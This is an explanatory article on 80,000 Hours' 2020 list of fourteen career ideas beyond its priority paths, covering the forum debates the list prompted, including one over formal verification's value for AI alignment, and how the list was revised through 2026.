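# 80,000 Hours' 2020 list of promising careers beyond its priority paths

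## Why 80,000 Hours published a second list of careers

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit named for the rough number of working hours in a career, researches and gives free advice on how people can use their careers to address pressing world problems. It already had a list of careers that it recommended above all others when, on 26 June 2020, staff member Arden Koehler posted a second list of fourteen career ideas on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. These ideas, such as history and information security, looked promising, but the charity had not studied them enough, or could not recommend them to enough people, to add them to the first list.

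The organisation grew out of a talk that Benjamin Todd, then an undergraduate, and William MacAskill gave in Oxford in early 2011. Just over twenty people came, and about six of them later made large changes to their careers, according to the charity's podcast episode *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020). Todd turned down a job in finance to run the project. He reasoned that helping even one person a year into a high-impact career would do more good than one person's own work could.

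80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others and act on them. Much of 80,000 Hours' advice rests on the belief that some ways of helping do far more good than others. Todd said in the interview that some options might do more than a hundred times as much good as others, so ten years of work in the better area could do as much good as a thousand in the worse one.

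By 2020 the charity also worked from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Rob Wiblin, its director of research, explained the reasoning on the podcast. He said that the welfare of future people counts for something, that there may be a great many of them because humanity could last a very long time, and that people alive now can sometimes change those future lives in a predictable direction, for example by stopping an asteroid that would kill everyone. Todd granted that any of these premises could be false, but he thought the argument still held because it depends on expected value (the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability), and the possible benefit is vast. Some critics reply that long-run effects are too chaotic to steer. Others hold that morality is about making people happy, not creating more happy people. Wiblin and Todd did not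 claim to have settled these questions, but they thought longtermism was a good bet, partly because so few others had taken it up, given that future people have no votes or money.

Personal fit is how well a person is likely to do in a career compared with others who might enter it. Career capital is the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that make later work more effective. Either can outweigh a career's place in a general ranking. Todd described someone choosing between management consulting and a realistic chance of a television show in India as a magician. The charity preferred magic, which would be a more impressive achievement and would teach the person how to build an audience in an important country. But a careers list won't include "magician in India", and Wiblin said that readers often thought the charity was steering them into a few standard tracks.

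### The priority paths before June 2020

Those tracks were the priority paths, careers that 80,000 Hours had investigated and placed among its top recommendations. In an earlier forum post 80,000 Hours had named ten:

- AI policy and strategy
- technical research on AI safety
- grantmaking in top problem areas
- work in effective altruist organisations
- operations management in organisations that work on global catastrophic risks or effective altruism
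- global priorities research, the study of which problems matter most
- strategy and research on biological risks
- becoming a specialist on China
- earning to give in quantitative trading, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate
- research on the psychology of decision-making, and putting it into practice

The post described the priority paths as "extremely competitive". There were still about ten of them when Todd and Wiblin recorded their interview in November 2019. AI policy was at the top of the list, though Todd said the order was not really a ranking. Operations management had moved down slightly because people had read the charity's articles about it and taken the jobs.

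Todd gave two reasons for not simply adding more priority paths. First, a path had to have room for quite a lot of people, or the advice would go out of date as soon as a few readers followed it. It would be great to have a couple of historians working on global priorities, for example, but only a couple. Second, no one had had time to look into some of the other ideas. The charity was considering information security, after a forum post by Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, and Todd also mentioned AI hardware, non-technical jobs at AI companies and founding nonprofits. At least five of the fourteen ideas in the June list were therefore already under discussion seven months earlier. Todd also described a problem that the list would try to fix, which was that people tended to treat the priority paths as comprehensive when they were "really just a list of ideas to consider".

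### What readers thought the charity believed

80,000 Hours wrote in *Our mistakes*, its public record of errors, that from about 2017 to 2019 it had given the impression of focusing on AI to the exclusion of other promising longtermist work. In November 2019, a forum user complained that the charity had narrowed its aim to getting people into AI safety work.

In early 2020 Brenton Mayer, a member of staff at 80,000 Hours, informally polled several highly engaged members of the movement on how important they thought the organisation considered AI, then asked colleagues for their own views. The community members thought that staff valued AI careers, relative to other longtermist priorities, two to five times more highly than they did. They also thought 80,000 Hours wanted about twice as large a share of the movement's labour to go into AI as it really did.

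The exact multiples are unreliable because they come from only "several" people and the charity did not publish the questions. The direction of the error is harder to dismiss. If people who followed the charity closely misjudged its views by a factor of two or more, casual readers probably did no better.

A blunt correction was available: tell effective altruists that most of them should not work on AI. Staff decided against it. They had once written a similar post about earning to give, and readers had absorbed a much stronger message than the charity intended. Since AI safety remained its top problem, an overreaction would have been costly. They chose gentler measures, among them a podcast episode with Ben Garfinkel that aired concerns about the movement's focus on AI, and new, broader lists of problems and careers. (The worry did not last: 80,000 Hours later chose to concentrate on helping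 the transition to artificial general intelligence go well.)

In its annual review for 2019, prepared that November and released the following April, 80,000 Hours (2020) also admitted that it had not made it clear enough that high-impact jobs exist outside effective altruism organisations. A year earlier, staff had noticed that the number of people in the movement seeking jobs at those organisations was out of proportion to the openings. They published a post making the point, but complaints on the forum continued. 80,000 Hours concluded that staff should have written more short posts and raised the subject on the podcast. Staff also enlarged the job board, almost entirely with vacancies outside effective altruism organisations.

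Correcting either this error or the one about AI would leave the other in place. For example, a reader could know that the charity cared about pandemics and nuclear war and still apply only to the same few employers.

### The dispute over a narrow focus

In April 2020 Todd set out on the forum what 80,000 Hours would and would not provide. More than half of its effort would go to English-speaking people aged 20 to 35 who might have at least a 5% chance of succeeding in a priority path. About 30% would go to other ways of tackling its priority problems, or problems that might become priorities. The remaining 20% would go to a wider range of roles and problems. The priority problems were AI, biological risks, global priorities research, building effective altruism, nuclear security, institutional decision-making and extreme climate risks.

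Todd acknowledged that people lost out if they were over 35 or under 20, wanted advice in other languages, were drawn to global health or factory farming, or could do a lot of good in a career that was not close to a priority path. He hoped other groups would serve them.

The charity's small staff explains much of this. It had the equivalent of about 14 full-time workers, only one of them a full-time writer. It expected to advise 200 to 300 people in 2020, spending three or four hours on each, and could speak to only about a fifth of those who applied. With one writer, it could produce a page of short entries with links, but full investigations of a dozen more careers would have taken years.

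The most critical reply came from weeatquince, a former community organiser who was disappointed that the charity had become so focused on the long-term future. Weeatquince had seen people drift away from effective altruism for that reason. One person had "pretended to be super interested in AI" to get career coaching. Weeatquince also left a coaching session with the charity suspecting a hidden agenda, and reported a wider fear of bait-and-switch, in which the movement offers open-minded help with doing good and then gives an answer it had already chosen. Another commenter pointed out that the charity's front page did not mention longtermism.

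Todd replied that going broader would make the community more inclusive but would shift effort to areas where the charity expected far less impact. If 80,000 Hours refused to rank problems, its advice would lose one of its most informative parts. Todd thought that promoting causes the staff did not believe in would create a bait-and-switch, since readers would reasonably infer the charity's values from what it promoted. He thought it would be better for people who prioritise global poverty to give the advice on global poverty careers.

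Weeatquince was not persuaded, arguing that civil servants have political opinions and still give ministers impartial advice, and that local organisers of effective altruism groups manage something similar. Todd answered that the charity had a duty to the people whose lives it was trying to improve as well as to its readers, and that this required choosing between causes. Todd also conceded that the charity had sometimes portrayed itself as a more general source of careers advice than it was, and regretted any disappointment this had caused. One of its advisers added that the team had been too prescriptive in the past. Weeatquince withdrew the statement that the charity was clearly doing something wrong, calling it overly harsh.

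Weeatquince and Todd ended up fairly close on whether readers had been under a false impression. Weeatquince's evidence was a handful of anecdotes, some of them years old, but Todd did not contest the basic point. They still disagreed about whether the focus itself was right. That depends on how much causes differ in effectiveness, which Todd said a comment thread could not settle. Koehler did not try to settle it in the June list, but looked for careers that might improve the long-term future, so readers who wanted to work on global poverty gained little guidance from the list.

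### The posts of June 2020

On 22 June, Koehler (2020) published a companion to the careers list, *Problem areas beyond 80,000 Hours' current priorities*. It listed global issues that might be as pressing as the charity's existing priorities, including war between great powers, the governance of outer space, voting reform, surveillance and the risk of a totalitarian regime that never falls.

The reasoning there applies equally to careers. Because people's talents and experience differ, the most pressing problem for someone equally good at anything can be the wrong choice for many actual people. Returns also diminish as more people work on the same few problems, while a larger community benefits more from what its explorers learn. And 80,000 Hours might have ranked the problems wrongly. Many of its advisers guessed that 5–20% of the movement's resources should ideally go to issues it had not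 historically worked on much, and 80,000 Hours thought the actual share was well below that. Even the upper end of that range would leave four-fifths of resources for the issues the movement had historically worked on.

80,000 Hours published the careers list four days later, and its reasons for keeping ideas off the main list varied. It said information security might be as good as a priority path for many people, but staff had barely investigated it. Research management would probably do less good than a priority path for someone who could succeed equally in either, but it could still be the best option for someone with the right fit. Becoming a public intellectual could have enormous impact, but few people can do it, and those who try can easily do harm.

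On 29 June, Wiblin (2020) took the argument to a broader audience in *Consider a wider range of jobs, paths and problems*. He linked to both lists and complained that many people who wanted to improve the long-term future were fixated on a handful of organisations with an explicit connection to effective altruism, longtermism or AI. Some of those organisations were excellent, but thousands of people could not all work at them.

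Wiblin suspected that the attraction was partly social. These organisations publicise their work, they offer colleagues who share one's worldview, and friends immediately recognise the job as worthy. 80,000 Hours had also talked about them more. Wiblin feared that people would think too little for themselves and repeatedly apply for a tiny number of posts that might not even suit them, while building less career capital than they could elsewhere. The charity's job board then listed 374 vacancies across its longtermist categories, including 131 in AI and 95 in international coordination, many of them at organisations unconnected to effective altruism. Wiblin still thought that anyone who could get a job at DeepMind, the AI company, probably should take it.

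The first commenter suggested that people may crowd towards a few organisations because they expect those organisations to produce the vast majority of the impact. The commenter asked whether Wiblin thought they were mistaken, or only that applicants should spread out regardless. Another reader suggested that spreading out could make sense even if a few organisations matter most, because the movement may have found only some of them and others may not exist yet. The known organisations could probably still fill their posts, and some of the people who went elsewhere might discover or found the missing ones.

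The objection is persuasive largely because of what the charity itself teaches. If one job does a hundred times as much good as another, a 1% chance of getting it is worth as much as the certainty of the lesser job, so applying to the same five employers for years can seem sensible. But this calculation leaves out the other applicants. An employer with several strong candidates will fill the post anyway, so one more applicant adds only their chance of being hired multiplied by how much better they would do the job than the runner-up. Nobody in the thread had evidence of how large that difference usually is. Todd had reported one relevant case on the podcast, in which people from outside the movement filled its operations jobs more easily than the charity expected. For at least that kind of work, Wiblin's advice is sound even if most of the impact does come from a few places. It may not be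 for specialised research posts with few qualified candidates.

A third commenter agreed with Wiblin but still felt stuck, because they knew too little about options outside the top paths and organisations to plan around them. They did not think longer write-ups from 80,000 Hours would solve this. In several years of revising their career plan, they had found plenty of material on why to choose a given path but much less on how to pursue it.

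## The fourteen ideas and what readers disputed

80,000 Hours began the list by asking six advisers which careers more people in effective altruism should explore, and which ones people, including 80,000 Hours, undervalued (Koehler, 2020, *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths*). Staff wanted ideas that seemed good for the long-term future and fell outside the existing priority paths. If an idea met both criteria and came up twice, they presumed it belonged on the list. They then spent "a little time" on each and wrote up the most promising.

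Two mentions among six people is a low bar. Koehler did not name the advisers or publish how many of them had suggested each idea, so a reader can't tell which ideas had broad support and which had only two backers. That is tolerable because Koehler was offering only a list of leads. One commenter was glad to see any method at all. They had experienced the charity as a "black box", yet had quit a teaching job and moved to the UK on its advice.

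Staff might leave an idea off the main list because they had not yet written its profile, had barely investigated it, expected it usually to do less good than a priority path, or thought it was too risky or had too few positions to recommend widely. Some ideas fit more than one of these reasons, and Koehler only implied the reason for a few. Koehler thought all the ideas would suit self-motivated people who could keep working out for themselves how to do the most good, since their colleagues might not think about it the same way.

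### Careers that staff had barely studied

Koehler's example of an unwritten profile was policy work outside AI and biological risks. This could include protecting elections against authoritarian backsliding, promoting peace between countries, reducing extreme climate risks, or campaigning for approval voting, in which voters may back as many candidates as they like. It could also include giving future generations some representation, as a bill then before the UK parliament aimed to do. Koehler thought many of these could match the priority paths, but did not know what someone should ultimately aim for. Koehler advised starting in a plausible area and choosing a goal later, with more knowledge and career capital.

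The case for information security was more definite. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had argued that bioengineering and machine learning would need better protection from theft, tampering and misuse as they became more powerful. They had found few security experts working on catastrophic risks and predicted high demand over the next ten years. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, agreed on the charity's podcast that the field would become more important, but doubted that AI and biology deserved special emphasis. Koehler suggested working on security at a leading AI company, or first building a career in government or a large technology firm. Beginners might do better to investigate real systems and enter hacking competitions than to collect certificates. The charity's reservation was that its staff had not studied how people in the field succeed.

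The argument for AI hardware was looser. If AI is important and depends on specialised chips, people who understand the chips will probably find some way to be useful. They might advise governments on export controls, help AI projects prove how much computing power they are using, meet the hardware needs of safety-minded companies, or forecast AI progress. Forecasting appears nowhere else in the list, and social science has no entry either. Koehler had found no research setting out a strategy for hardware experts, so anyone who took this path would have to devise one.

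Koehler also recommended jobs at leading AI companies for people who are neither engineers nor policy specialists. They could recruit safety-minded researchers, design internal reviews of social impact, speak publicly about safety, or run operations for a safety team. Koehler warned that some of these jobs might have only "a veneer of contributing to AI safety".

One of the fourteen ideas was to explore a neglected global problem, which Koehler called too "amorphous and uncertain" to be a priority path. Someone would train in a little-studied area, find mentors, and then either start building the field or report that it was not worth pursuing, which would save other people time.

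80,000 Hours also suggested becoming a specialist on Russia or India, extending its case for China specialists. It reasoned that other powerful countries matter too and that Western organisations need people who understand them. The career would best suit someone who came from the country or had lived there for a long time. Koehler's standard for fluency was being able to write a newspaper article about longtermism in Russian.

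A commenter suggested looking further ahead, to countries that might become powerful in two to five decades, such as Indonesia, which had the world's fourth-largest population and sixteenth-largest economy. The commenter reasoned that many effective altruists were in their twenties and would probably have most of their influence in their forties and fifties, when they might be among the few experts on Indonesia. Every foreign ministry, by contrast, already had plenty of people working on Russia. The commenter admitted to having spent less than ten minutes on Indonesia, and pointed out that a country few people consider important offers few jobs or grants to those who study it.

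Koehler found the basic case compelling but asked whether anyone extrapolating fifty years earlier would have predicted the current balance of power. If not, the bet might not be worth making. Koehler was more enthusiastic about encouraging effective altruism groups in such countries, because their members would have reasons to live there anyway. This approach also addresses the shortage of jobs. An Indonesian civil servant loses little if Indonesia's rise never comes, compared with what a foreigner could lose after spending ten years learning the language and politics.

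### Careers with few places or high risks

History was first on the list. Koehler wanted people to study long trends and turning points, such as the industrial revolution, moral progress and the growth of social movements, because these might show what could cause similar changes in the future. Open Philanthropy had commissioned its own studies of the history of philanthropy after finding little existing work that met its needs. But academic jobs are scarce, and people who fail to get one have few other options with a humanities doctorate.

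A reader proposed economic history as a way round this. Economists study subjects as varied as gender roles and religion, they work in archives, and a doctorate in economics opens other careers. This route doesn't create more posts for historians, but it gives people who fail to get one much better alternatives. 80,000 Hours kept the advice in a later profile, *Historian of large societal trends, inflection points, progress, or collapse*, and sensibly added that the person needs quantitative skills.

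Another commenter, Michael, was about six months into longtermist research and had no background in academic history. He listed topics he wanted historians to study, including recovery from societal collapse, attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the record of people who predicted catastrophe. He had noticed a pattern in which effective altruists without historical training wrote brief analyses, other people perhaps based big decisions on them, and nobody followed up with more rigorous work. This is a better argument for the career than the general importance of history, because it is clear who would use the work. As a counterexample, Michael noted that the research group AI Impacts had studied sudden jumps in technological progress without trained historians, and he thought its work might be more useful for decisions than most academic historians' would have been.

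Public intellectuals can spread important ideas, such as concern for future people or awareness of catastrophic risks, to very large audiences. Koehler thought academia was a good starting point because it gives people expertise and credibility, but that succeeding as a public intellectual was probably even harder than succeeding as an academic. Journalism had similar attractions and the same two drawbacks. It is competitive, especially for the long articles, books and documentaries that suit complex ideas, and a journalist with poor judgement can direct public attention to the wrong things.

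Starting a nonprofit carried different risks. Most new organisations struggle, and they draw money and staff away from existing ones. If the first organisation in a field makes poor progress, others may avoid the problem altogether. Koehler therefore advised working on a problem first and starting an organisation only after finding a gap that no existing one could fill, rather than setting out to be a founder.

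The most unusual idea was to create a philanthropic fund that would last for more than a century. If the best opportunities to do good lie far in the future, money invested now could pay for them. Few if any financial vehicles can reliably last that long, earn good returns and stick to their purpose. Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to give effectively, was exploring the idea, but Koehler expected the work to need only a handful of people.

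### Assistants, research managers and community work

Koehler wrote that some people may be extraordinarily productive yet spend much of their time on administration. A highly talented personal assistant could make such a person 10% more productive, or perhaps more, which would be "like having a tenth (or more) as much impact as they would have".

Koehler gave no evidence for the 10%, but it is plausible. If a scientist works fifty hours a week and spends thirty of them on research, an assistant who takes over three hours of paperwork lets the scientist spend 10% more time on research.

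The harder part is working out what would have happened otherwise. In an invented example, the scientist does as much good as twenty typical researchers, so an assistant who makes the scientist 10% more productive adds the equivalent of two researchers. If the next-best applicant would have achieved a 7% gain, worth 1.4 researchers, hiring the better assistant adds only 0.6. If the next-best applicant would have achieved 9%, it adds 0.2, and if nobody else suitable had applied, it adds the full two.

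None of this makes assistants less valuable than researchers, because a researcher usually has a runner-up too. The comparison depends on which job has the bigger gap between its best candidate and the next, which Koehler's entry did not address. An assistant's impact also depends heavily on picking the right person to assist, because ten per cent of a mediocre project is not much.

Koehler put research managers in the same entry, as people who help prioritise projects and coordinate research, fundraising and communications. The forum user anon_ea objected that this undersold the job, because a head of research can decide what a whole organisation studies, which is very different from helping with other people's work. Anon_ea gave the example of Jade Leung at GovAI, an AI governance research group, and quoted another researcher, Jess Whittlestone, who thought she might do more good by building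 a team with a shared strategy than through her own research.

Koehler agreed that a higher-impact job of this kind plausibly existed and promised to clarify the entry. The distinction matters to the ranking because an assistant's contribution is limited by the productivity of the person being helped, while someone who moves twenty researchers from a useless question to a useful one may do more good than any of them. However, that person could also move researchers to a worse question.

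The last of these supporting roles was meeting a need in the effective altruism community, for example by giving legal advice, helping authors promote their books, or running a student or local group. People could do much of this work part-time while learning about other fields. Koehler admitted that the charity might be biased towards its own community, and recommended the work mainly to people who already knew the movement well and had the relevant skills.

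### The case against formal verification

The longest argument in the comments was about formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a computer system meets a written specification. Specialists often use a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof written by a person or an AI system. Koehler thought better proof assistants might help with cybersecurity and with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Developers might prove that an AI system had the properties needed for safety, or use proof assistants to generate programs that solved part of the alignment problem.

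Rohin Shah, who did a doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and now works on AI safety at DeepMind, could not see how this would have much impact on alignment. He divided the task into two steps: proving that a design has the desired property, then proving that the finished system matches the design.

For example, a lift's designers want it never to move with its doors open. They can write rules for the motor and doors and prove that a lift following those rules will never do so. But this doesn't prove that the lift's code follows the rules, and a programmer's mistake could cause it to break them.

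According to Shah, people usually do the first job with ordinary mathematics, which is several orders of magnitude easier than verifying a whole system directly. They use formal verification for the second, and for complex systems its specification often comes from the first proof. Formal verification is therefore good at catching bugs. But alignment researchers worry most about an AI system that works against people, and Shah struggled to think of a bug that would cause this in a soundly designed system. Even if a programmer accidentally put a minus sign in front of the reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour in training, Shah expected someone to notice long before the system became a threat.

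Koehler asked whether proof assistants might sometimes succeed where ordinary mathematics was impractical. Shah answered that this was rare, because they mostly automate small details that a mathematician would not bother to write down, so using one generally takes longer. Shah granted that the skill might be valuable in cybersecurity, but said a person with that aim should probably just become a cybersecurity expert. Shah conceded that the argument was not "super compelling", because it is hard to prove that no path to impact exists.

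Others in the thread mostly agreed with Shah. One had attended a conference on the subject and remembered only applications that caught bugs, such as checking air traffic control software. This commenter guessed that such work didn't need much more research or people interested in effective altruism. Another, who knew both fields, also agreed but described how proofs might be central. People would build a very simple AI system and prove it aligned. That system would design a more capable successor and prove the successor aligned, and so on. Humans could check each proof by computer even if they could never have found it themselves. The commenter called the idea very rough, and in 2022 added that they did not consider formal verification a promising career.

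The best defence came later from a commenter who had worked on proof assistants as an undergraduate. They argued that published proofs contain mistakes fairly often, so with stakes this high it could be worth checking the first step by computer too. They said the tools were immature but might one day be quicker than working by hand. They also doubted that design and implementation would separate cleanly in future AI systems.

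That last doubt is the most serious, though it doesn't clearly favour formal verification. Engineers write the rules a lift follows, but a neural network's rules emerge from training, so there may be no design to prove anything about. In that case, a proof assistant would have no specification to work from either.

*High impact careers in formal verification* (2021), a forum essay prompted by Koehler's entry, focuses on this difficulty. Its author enjoyed working with proof assistants but saw a two-thirds to three-quarters chance that AI safety was not a route to impact for experts in such tools. Verifying a system requires stating in advance what it should do, and nobody could yet do that for a safe AI system beyond vague demands such as not killing everybody. A proof based on an incomplete specification can also make people overconfident. Scale was another obstacle, since the largest verified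 project the author had heard of contained 8,700 lines of code. The author still thought that verifying critical components of a system might be useful, and that experts might help to write technical standards. A commenter who had worked in both fields replied that most effective altruists who would be good at verification would do more good in alignment research.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reported that AI coding assistants were becoming good at writing proof scripts, which weakens Shah's point about slow tools but does not solve the specification problem. The dispute has continued in talks such as *Formal Verification is Overrated*, whose speaker likes the technique but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

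### What changed in the August version

On 3 August 2020, Koehler published a revised list on the charity's website as *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths*. It kept the same fourteen ideas and most of the wording. Koehler had also edited the June post, so comparing the two versions doesn't show every change that readers prompted. The commenter on economic history had quoted a sentence about topics that had "received attention from historians" and pointed out that two of the examples were by anthropologists. The post now refers to "historians and other academics". The advice to consider economics probably dates from the same edit, since Koehler promised to revise the entry in response. Koehler also linked to Michael's history topics, which Michael had expanded into a separate post.

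The August version also reflected two other objections. The entry on Russia and India became one on "Russia, India, or another potentially powerful country", and Koehler now advised people early in their careers to think about which countries would be influential in a few decades. In the entry on formal verification, Koehler removed the suggestion that developers might prove an AI system safe. Koehler kept the more modest hope of generating programs for parts of the alignment problem, but added that someone would first have to specify those parts correctly. The comment thread probably prompted these changes, since Koehler had told Shah that the charity's AI specialists would see the comments. 80,000 Hours kept the narrower claim in its later profile, *Expert on formal verification*, and linked to the criticism.

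Anon_ea had less success. Koehler promised to clarify the entry on research managers, but anon_ea replied that it looked the same as before, and the August version still likened the job to operations work. The main addition was a sentence defending the value of helping other people have more impact, which was not the point in dispute.

Readers also proposed new careers. One wanted scientists to look for technologies at the intersections of disciplines that could reduce catastrophic risks, and planned to look for antiviral measures at the intersection of physics and virology. Koehler thought this might belong under global priorities research, which was already a priority path. Another reader had written up a career in nuclear weapons security, but 80,000 Hours added neither idea to the list.

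The order of the ideas is a less reliable clue to what staff thought that summer, because they probably moved two of the ideas up later. The charity's page now lists jobs at AI companies second and research managers third. Giving Compass, a website for donors, reproduced the August headings in the June order, with jobs at AI companies twelfth and research managers eighth.

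## How the list was revised from 2021 to 2026

Koehler wrote in the August version that 80,000 Hours would not keep the post up to date and would instead maintain its main article on high-impact careers, which covered the priority paths and the fourteen ideas. Koehler expected some of the ideas to become priority paths or merge into existing ones.

### Founders move up in 2022

Nonprofit entrepreneurship seems to have been the first of the fourteen to reach the main list. 80,000 Hours had kept it off in 2020 because it was so risky. The organisation first published a full review of the career in November 2021, according to its *Topic archive*.

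On 25 March 2022, Todd announced an updated top ten on Twitter. In *Which career paths are highest-impact?*, Todd (2022) explained that staff began with the most pressing global problems and asked what was holding back progress on each. They then looked for careers that could help and that at least 30 people could pursue, and ranked these by impact, assuming that a person would fit each equally well.

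In 2019 Todd had said only that a priority path needed room for quite a lot of people, and 30 is a low threshold for that. Even that threshold would exclude the century-long philanthropic fund and perhaps history, but it doesn't explain why information security and AI hardware were still missing, since both fields could easily take 30 more people.

Todd explained the main changes. Founding new projects joined the list because funding for the charity's top problems had grown, and the main shortage was now of people to start projects. For a similar reason, earning to give moved down to a group of about 25 "sometimes recommended" careers. Operations management returned because new organisations were trying to grow quickly. Technical AI safety overtook AI policy at the top as demand for engineers rose, although Todd called the ranking "sketchy" and said personal fit usually mattered more. Among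 the sometimes recommended careers, Todd highlighted a new entry on organising a local effective altruism group, which Koehler had included under meeting the community's needs.

Founders were on the main list only briefly and had been removed by December 2023. Todd's argument had depended on plentiful funding. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the movement lost a major donor, FTX's chief executive Sam Bankman-Fried. 80,000 Hours said it deeply regretted having held him up as a good example of earning to give. The loss of money may have made founders less of a priority, but that is a guess from the timing.

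### Information security and AI hardware join the main list in 2023

On 16 January 2023, Jarrah Bloomfield posted the charity's new review of information security on the Effective Altruism Forum. *80,000 Hours career review* (Bloomfield, 2023) used the example of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. Podesta was suspicious of a forged email about his account, but the campaign's IT team mistakenly called it legitimate. They gave him a safe link for changing his password, but he or one of his staff apparently clicked the link in the forged email. Russian intelligence hackers then leaked private campaign emails in the last weeks of the race.

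The charity explained the promotion in *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, probably published at about the same time. Staff repeated the 2020 argument about theft and misuse, and added that the many people they had spoken to at important organisations, particularly AI companies, often said security jobs mattered but were hard to fill. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also expected the number of information security analysts to grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. Someone who followed the advice but never found a high-impact job would still have skills other employers wanted.

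The employment forecast is weak evidence for the charity's case, because most of those analysts will protect ordinary businesses. The AI companies' comments to staff are more relevant, since they concern the jobs readers would be aiming for. But the main difference from 2020 was that someone had studied the career.

80,000 Hours promoted AI hardware in the same way. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote the review as a contractor, according to IAPS's *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*. The charity had been short of writers in 2020, and it got round the shortage here by hiring him. In *Expert in AI hardware*, Grunewald (2023) expected people with this knowledge to be in particularly high demand in AI policy and research. This expected demand is the most likely reason for the promotion.

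Both careers and work on nuclear weapons were among the eleven on the main list by December 2023, according to *Which of these career paths will 80,000 Hours list as the highest-impact*, a question on the prediction-market site Manifold. A reader had proposed work on nuclear weapons in the comments on the June version.

### The decision to concentrate on advanced AI

80,000 Hours had published the fourteen ideas partly to correct readers who thought it cared about little except AI. By July 2022, it thought its recent content was more likely to have understated than overstated how highly it ranked AI.

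The charity went much further on 20 March 2025, when it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would focus its proactive effort on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. AI had been its top-ranked problem since 2016, but staff now thought AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They also saw a chance to influence it before governments and companies settled on laws and norms. In 2026 they changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" because they had come to think AGI was likelier to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they gave neither period a probability above one half.

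The charity said it would do "little to no investigation" of careers in areas unrelated to AI. Old articles would stay online, perhaps less prominently, and new ones would have to help AI go better. That would still allow some work in other fields, such as preventing AI from making biological weapons easier to build. 80,000 Hours called the decision a bet that might not pay off and acknowledged that some people would prefer its older, broader approach. It still did not think that everyone should work on AI, and it invited others to start careers services for the areas it was leaving.

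Writing more about AI could have fixed the problem the charity noticed in 2022, but the 2025 decision also ended most of its research on other topics. This mattered a great deal for ideas Koehler had listed because nobody had studied them. A history career, for example, was now unlikely to get the kind of investigation that had led the charity to promote information security.

A shortage of staff explains less of this than it did in 2020. The charity grew from the equivalent of 14.7 full-time staff and contractors in 2020 to 36.8 in 2024, and its annual costs rose from about $3.2 million to $10.4 million, according to its review of 2023 to mid-2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025). But it said it still lacked the capacity to cover AI safety well, and wanted to do that first. On the job board, staff began to highlight AI jobs and rely more on outside evaluators for jobs in global health, climate change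 and animal welfare.

### From a ranking to a longer list

In September 2025, the main list still had the same eleven careers, with information security fourth and AI hardware fifth. 80,000 Hours ranked them roughly by expected impact, and warned that the best jobs in a lower-ranked career would often be better than most jobs in a higher-ranked one. Below them was an unranked list of other promising careers, including founding organisations, research management and long-term philanthropic funds. History was further down, among older reviews that the charity described as "a little out of date".

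By June 2026, staff had replaced the ranking with 24 careers in 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths*. They labelled six of them a "key bottleneck":

- AI safety fieldbuilding, which means getting more people to work on the main problems in AI
- grantmaking
- pandemic prevention and biosecurity
- US electoral politics
- scaling organisations, or helping effective ones to grow tenfold
- technical governance, which connects technical expertise with policy

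None of the six was among Koehler's fourteen ideas, though some overlap with them. The six come first, and each group is in alphabetical order, with careers that lack a finished profile at the end, so the order no longer shows which careers the charity thinks best. Staff had not yet published profiles for five careers, including scaling organisations and technical governance, but all five had one by August.

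In the table, "archive" means a career was not on the June 2026 list, but 80,000 Hours still had a review of it online in August 2026.

| Idea in 2020 | Main reason it was not a priority path in 2020 | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Few academic posts | Older reviews | Archive |
| Non-technical jobs at AI companies | Unclear which jobs help | Unranked list, as AI company jobs in general | Archive, as a review of whether to work at such a company |
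| Research manager or personal assistant | Research management usually does less good | Research management on the unranked list; assistants absent | Split: research management listed, assistants in the archive |
| Policy outside AI and biological risks | No profile yet | Government policy jobs on the unranked list | Split up: diplomacy and congressional staffing listed; original entry in the archive |
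| Specialist on Russia, India or another power | None given | Absent | Archive |
| AI hardware | Little investigated | Promoted: ranked fifth | Listed |
| Information security | Little investigated | Promoted: ranked fourth | Renamed AI security |
| Public intellectual | Few can succeed; risk of harm | Unranked list | Renamed public thought leadership |
| Journalism | Few can succeed; risk of harm | No clear entry | Listed |
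| Formal verification | Little investigated | Absent | Archive |
| Meeting a need in effective altruism | None given | Part of a career ranked eighth | Part of effective altruism fieldbuilding |
| Starting a nonprofit | High risk | Unranked list | Renamed founding new organisations |
| Long-term philanthropic fund | Only a few people needed | Unranked list | Archive |
| Exploring a neglected problem | Too uncertain | Absent | Archive |

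Judging by their subjects, policy seems to correspond to diplomacy and congressional staffing, and community work to effective altruism fieldbuilding. If these matches are right, eight of the fourteen ideas remained at least partly among the top careers, and six were only in the archive.

A place on the list also meant less in 2026, because the list was more than twice as long. Journalism, for example, had no clear entry on the careers page in September 2025, but an older version of the site's menu, which 80,000 Hours still used on some pages in early 2026, had it under "other promising paths". Its later place among 24 top careers may be due more to the new format than to any change of mind.

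An idea's absence from a list also doesn't show that the charity rejected it. In June 2025 the charity removed building effective altruism, institutional decision-making and global priorities research from its separate list of problems. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) says staff still considered them very important, but removed them because readers found it confusing to compare ways of solving problems with the problems themselves.

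The 2025 strategy probably explains some of the changes in the table. Specialising on Russia or exploring a neglected problem would usually have little to do with AI, so new research on them would be unlikely to meet the charity's test. But the strategy can't explain all of the changes, because journalism is among the top careers and jobs at AI companies are not. 80,000 Hours warned in 2025 that those jobs carried a substantial risk of doing harm, which may be why it now asks whether people should take them at all.

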